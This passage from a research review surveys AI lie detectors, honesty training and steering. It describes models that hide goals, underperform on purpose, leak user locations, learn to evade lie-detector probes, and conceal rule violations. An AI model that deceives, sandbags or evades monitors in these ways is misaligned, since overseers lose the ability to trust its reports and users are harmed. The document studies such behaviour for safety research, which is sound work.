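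The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions where the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) tells the model to answer incorrectly. Answering these questions truthfully means disobeying the system prompt, so the probe can't use obedience as a stand-in for truth.

| Probe | AUROC, separate prompts | AUROC, shared persona prompt | AUROC, instruction test |
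|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill (instructed honesty) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |

The new probe's perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, since its training data targeted that weakness. Its score with the shared persona prompt is stronger evidence, because its training data included no personas.

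But obedience cannot be the whole explanation. The DolusChat probe, which trains on honest and dishonest answers to the same prompts, had the worst score on the instruction test but did well with the shared persona prompt. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the instruction test almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that probes, possibly including their own, probably track other misleading features that nobody has identified.

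The 2022 complaint that the tools were very fragile was therefore fair, and it still applied to most probes in 2026. Some promising probes have performed close to chance or worse after researchers added "not" to a sentence, trained a lie into a model, or changed the prompt around an answer.

These results assume that the persona's false answers are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues measure lying against the default assistant's belief, not the persona's, because a user who hears that the Moon landing was staged receives the same misinformation whatever is happening inside the model. But Cooney and colleagues note that role-play might lead a model to adopt a false belief sincerely, so that repeating it would not be a lie. By that standard, a flat-earther persona who calls the Earth round would be lying, and the Did-You-Lie probe's reversed scores would be partly right. Llama probably didn't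 sincerely adopt the persona's beliefs, though. In a test where the persona privately held a false belief but had no instruction to voice it, the probe followed the default assistant's belief with an AUROC of 0.993.

Whether a lie detector should compare a statement with the default assistant's beliefs or the active persona's depends on what the detector is for. The default assistant's beliefs are a sensible standard for protecting users from falsehoods, though a user who asked for a flat-earther character is not being deceived and would find constant alarms annoying. The active persona's beliefs may matter more for finding hidden plans, because if only one persona has the plan, the default assistant may sincerely deny it.

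### Training on many more lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results. Their study, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model should know to be false. It distinguishes two kinds of falsehood:

- A contextual falsehood contradicts evidence in the transcript. For example, a program reports an error and the model tells the user that it ran successfully. Anyone who reads the transcript can label it.
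- An introspective falsehood can be labelled only with further knowledge of the model. Two models may deny a hidden goal in the same words, and only the one that has the goal is lying.

Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, so almost all the training data consists of them. The researchers wanted to know whether probes trained on them would also detect introspective falsehoods, which no monitor could identify from the visible answer alone. Their most powerful probe, the "axial" probe, is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. They usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's score when the answer is "Yes" with its score when the answer is "No".

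One test used lies that the researchers had not planted. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive topics, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The researchers used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which made the task easier and excluded at least 81% of each model's answers.

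For hidden goals, they used Cooney and colleagues' seven types of organism and one of their own. The axial probe's AUROC was 0.997 on their own organism, 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths, and between 0.81 and 0.94 on the other six. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught a median of 40% of the lies. If 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, a detector with those rates would catch 40 of them and raise 198 false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well with a much simpler method. They asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies, which caught a median of 39%.

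The contrast with Cooney and colleagues' results is partly due to different metrics. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, while the axial probe's median AUROC on the same seven types of organism was 0.94. Hollinsworth and colleagues investigated the remaining gap of 0.19 using simple probes trained on their data that read only one layer. These had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the axial probe's design accounts for roughly half to all of the gap. Any remainder could come from the training data, the questions or the choice of Qwen models, whose effects the researchers did not separate.

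In this comparison, the axial probe could also use activations computed from a chain of thought in which the model admits its goal. The main test removed the reasoning and added the question about truthfulness, and there the probe's AUROC on the two gender organisms was 0.81 and 0.83 instead of an average of 0.95. Neither score is better than the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.83.

The probes look more useful for monitoring AI agents. When researchers told agents to pursue a secret side task, the best probe detected it with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions scored 0.977 and cost much more to run.

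The FIBS evaluations do not include von Klinski and colleagues' instruction test or shared persona prompts, so the larger dataset may not have removed those weaknesses. These studies also do not train a model to evade its detector. A developer who used the detector during training could accidentally teach the model to do this.

### Goals a model does not know about

Another criticism from 2022 was that selecting for power and honesty together might produce models that seek power without knowing it. Such a model could honestly deny seeking power, so a lie detector would find no lie. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that is too unaware of its bad goals to report them.

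FAR.AI's own model organism is a possible example of this. When the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. With free-tier users, it behaves normally. It denies having a hidden goal in both cases. At a false positive rate of 2%, the axial probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may believe it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is honest, and an auditor who questioned only that persona would not learn how the model treats enterprise customers.

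They similarly suggest that the probe fails on the maths organism because that model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming when the conversation contains no maths. Its chain of thought tends to include "I am trained to underperform", whereas other organisms state what they know or do. When the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the model had underperformed on a maths question, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But that exchange also added evidence against the model's denial to the transcript, so the probe may have detected a contextual falsehood. The explanation is also hard to refute, because one can explain any missed lie by saying that the model did not believe it was lying.

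*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that probes also miss models that endorse their own misconduct. Even a perfect lie detector would miss these models, which is one reason Cooney and colleagues want auditors to look for undesired goals directly, whatever a model believes about itself.

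## Training and steering models not to lie

A lie detector doesn't change the model, so to prevent lies, developers have to train the model not to lie or adjust its activations while it runs.

### Why rewarding true answers is not enough

The obvious way to train a model not to lie is to ask it questions with known answers and reward it for correct answers. Friedl and colleagues analysed this approach mathematically. They describe the model's situation as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, such as whether a program works and what its error log contains. A variable is latent if the person asking the questions cannot observe it. They call an answer about a variable honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability, given what it has observed.

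An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess, even if the model isn't confident in it. If a model gives rain a 40% chance, cloud 35% and sun 25%, the honest answer is "rain".

Rewarding true answers encourages honest ones if whoever gives the rewards knows the truth. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose decisions are checked after the match by an infallible video review. He earns the most by calling whatever he thinks is most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable model with enough information always guesses correctly, so its answers are honest exactly when they are true.

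The trouble starts with questions that the evaluator cannot answer. Developers can train only on questions that somebody can check, and have to hope that the honesty carries over to the rest. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as working or broken without making a mistake, and the model learns to match every label. It could have learned either of two policies:

- Say whether the code works.
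- Say whether the engineer would think the code works.

Both policies earn the full reward in training. They differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model with the second policy would say that this code works even if it had found the bug. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator.

Their main theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method doesn't favor any of the models that perform optimally in training. Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. Adding more correct labels of the same kind doesn't help, because both models fit all of them.

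If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, repeating those mistakes earns more reward than correcting them. Every model that performs optimally is then an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator would judge correct. Random errors do less harm because a model cannot predict them.

The theorem shows that a dishonest outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods probably favour some solutions over others, and nobody has shown whether this helps or hurts honesty. The theorem also covers only methods that depend on the model's behaviour. An honest model and an evaluation simulator might have different activations even when they give the same answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods use activations to provide feedback.

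### Steering towards honest activations

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) trains a model on its activations instead of its answers. Ren and colleagues tried it on MASK, their benchmark of lying under pressure. It has four steps:

1. Give the model each training text with a prompt that asks for honesty and again with one that asks for dishonesty, and record the activations.
2. Subtract the dishonest activations from the honest ones. Call the difference v.
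3. Set a target for the original text, equal to its ordinary activations plus α·v. The number α controls how strong the push is.
4. Train a small set of extra weights in the earlier layers so that the activations in later layers move towards the target.

Suppose one activation is normally 2.0, but is 2.6 after the honest prompt and 1.6 after the dishonest one. Then v is 1.0, and with α = 0.5 the target is 2.5. After training, the model should behave more as it would after the honest prompt, even without that prompt.

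Ren and colleagues compared this with simply adding an instruction to be honest and truthful to the system prompt.

| Model | Gain from system prompt | Gain from LoRRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.8 points | 13.1 points |

Each method did better on one of the two models, so these results give little reason to prefer LoRRA to a sentence of instructions. Neither method came close to eliminating lies.

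Activation steering needs no training at all. It adds a vector to the activations each time the model runs, often at just one layer. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the push over many layers. They found an "honest" direction for each layer by comparing activations from honest and dishonest examples, then added it with a strength that depends on the layer number, ℓ:

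strength = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The push is strongest at layer μ, and σ controls how widely it spreads across layers. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, its strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

| Model | MASK honesty, no steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |
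| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |

Steering one layer made both of these Qwen models less honest, while spreading the steering across layers helped all three models and raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.8% to 38.0%. Góral and colleagues tested seven models, but they report that the method beat single-layer steering on six of them in their abstract and on five in their conclusion. The scores may be slightly too high, because they cover the whole benchmark, including the quarter used to choose the settings.

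Both methods derive their direction from the difference between honest and dishonest examples, and those examples may differ in more than honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many lie probes were actually detecting whether a model had followed its instructions. A steering vector could have the same flaw and make a model more obedient or more cautious as well as more honest.

### Training with a lie detector

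Developers could also use a lie detector to decide which answers to reward, but the model might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests when each happens.

In one hypothetical setup, a developer has two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't realise it is a lie, while expensive ones can always tell. The developer has the expensive labellers check 5% of the data and trains a probe on that portion. The probe then screens the rest, and an expensive labeller reviews any answer it flags.

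Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards:

- 2 for a lie that the probe does not flag
- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the probe flags

The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, a company's app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

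If the probe catches a share r of lies, a lie earns on average:

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for telling the truth, 2 for a lie that the detector misses, and −1 for a lie that it flags. If the detector flags a fraction r of lies, the average reward for lying is 2 − 3r, which is higher than the reward for the truth when r is below 1/3. The average is 1.4 when r is 20% and 0.5 when r is 50%. But this calculation assumes that the model's lies are a random sample. A model that learns which lies go unflagged can get nearly 2 per lie even when r is high.

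The simulated labellers usually, but not always, choose the answer with the higher reward. They prefer the lie with probability e^L / (e^L + e^T), where L is the reward for the lie and T the reward for the truth. This is about 73% for an unflagged lie. For a flagged lie, Cundy and Gleave give 5%, but their formula and rewards give about 12%. A reward of −2 for the flagged lie would give about 5%.

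The researchers then trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, on these preferences with two algorithms, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation). In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the ones that score best. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model doesn't write its own answers during training.

| Algorithm | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
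|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. This is far above the break-even rate of 1/3, as one would expect if the models had learned which lies succeed. With DPO, the share stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Three conditions favoured honesty:

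- **A high detection rate.** Cundy and Gleave recommend more than 90%.
- **Little exploration.** A model that learns from fixed answers has fewer chances to discover what the detector misses.
- **A strong tie to an honest model.** GRPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. At a detection rate of around 70%, increasing this penalty brought the share of lies towards zero.

The first condition may be hard to meet. The probe caught about 91% of the lies in DolusChat at a false positive rate of 1%, but it was trained on examples from the same dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe typically caught fewer than half of lies about hidden goals. The third condition requires an honest model to start from. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, and they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what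 a detector misses.

The criticisms Hendrycks and Woodside listed in 2022 included the worry that adaptive, self-aware models would get around honesty techniques. These experiments suggest that self-awareness isn't necessary, since ordinary training on rewards produced evasion in a fairly small model. They also show that evasion isn't inevitable. An honest model and an evasive one can both go unflagged, so Cundy and Gleave advise developers to check the trained model with a separate monitor that wasn't used in training.

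### Training models to admit falsehoods

A developer can train a model to admit its lies afterwards instead of trying to prevent every one. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) did this with GPT-4.1, using only 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a school-level factual question, correctly or incorrectly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The training covered both replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

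Li and colleagues then gave the model much longer tasks with a secret objective, which they instructed it in the system prompt to keep confidential. In one, it had to arrange flights for a group of visitors while secretly booking only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

When the researchers asked about hidden objectives, the original model always denied having one, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. They scored this with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits (recall, R) with the share of its admissions that are correct (precision, P):

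F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score rose from 0 to 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed 28–100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. But the trained model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before.

Another experiment tested whether the admissions have to match the facts or the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. They made two training sets, one in which the model correctly called its usual answer false, and one in which it incorrectly called that answer true, as it apparently believed. Training on the correct admissions mostly destroyed the effect on hidden objectives, while training on the admissions that matched the model's beliefs restored much of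 it.

This is direct evidence that the difference between honesty and truthfulness matters in training. If a model believes a wrong answer, rewarding it for calling that answer false teaches it to say something it doesn't believe. A developer training for honesty therefore has to know where the model is wrong, or leave out questions it might be wrong about.

The study has an important confound, because admitting the objective meant disobeying the system prompt and the training made the model less obedient in general. The model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. Another limitation is that the objectives came from the prompt. A model that had acquired a goal in training might be unable to describe it.

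OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a related method as an early proof of concept. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an OpenAI team including Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen and Gabriel Wu trained GPT-5 Thinking to disclose, when asked, any instructions or policies it had violated in its latest response. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model broke a rule and then hid the violation in 4.4% of stress tests. If this is a share of all tests, the model must have hidden a higher share of its violations. For example, if it broke a rule in 20% of tests, it would have hidden 22% of its violations.

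During training, the model's main answers became better at tricking a weak judge while its confessions became more accurate. The confessions are useful for monitoring, but somebody has to read them and act on them. Friedl and colleagues' theorem also seems to apply to whoever scores the confessions. A model could learn to confess only what the scorer could discover, and it would look perfectly honest until it did something the scorer could not detect.

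### Falsehoods that researchers did not plant

Most of these experiments study models that researchers prompted or trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they have the relevant knowledge.

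The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly and compiled over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. They then tried several ways to get more truthful answers, including these:

- A system prompt that asks for honesty or for neutral, accurate information.
- Fine-tuning on examples of honesty that have nothing to do with the censored topics.
- Few-shot prompting, which puts 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real one.
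- Text completion, in which the model continues a document instead of replying in a chat.

Another model scored each response from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The table also gives the share of responses that contradicted at least one of the facts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B score | Responses with falsehoods | Qwen3-VL-8B score | Responses with falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
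| System prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Text completion | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

The best method depended on the model. Few-shot prompting scored highest on the larger model. On the smaller one, it led to more correct facts but also slightly increased the share of responses with falsehoods. Honesty fine-tuning worked best on the smaller model. Across ten responses to each question, it raised the share of facts the model got right from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data did not cover the censored topics, so those facts must have come from the model's existing knowledge.

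Few-shot prompting and text completion also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with few-shot prompting and to 82.6 with text completion. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27.1 to 50.5 with few-shot prompting and to 75.6 with text completion.

But none of these methods eliminated the falsehoods, and it is not clear that they make a model more honest. Few-shot prompting also helped when the examples were ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness, and so did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset, although honesty data worked better. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of the most successful methods seem to weaken a model's ability to hide information instead of encouraging honesty. That is enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model is concealing, but not for a developer who wants a model to be honest by default.
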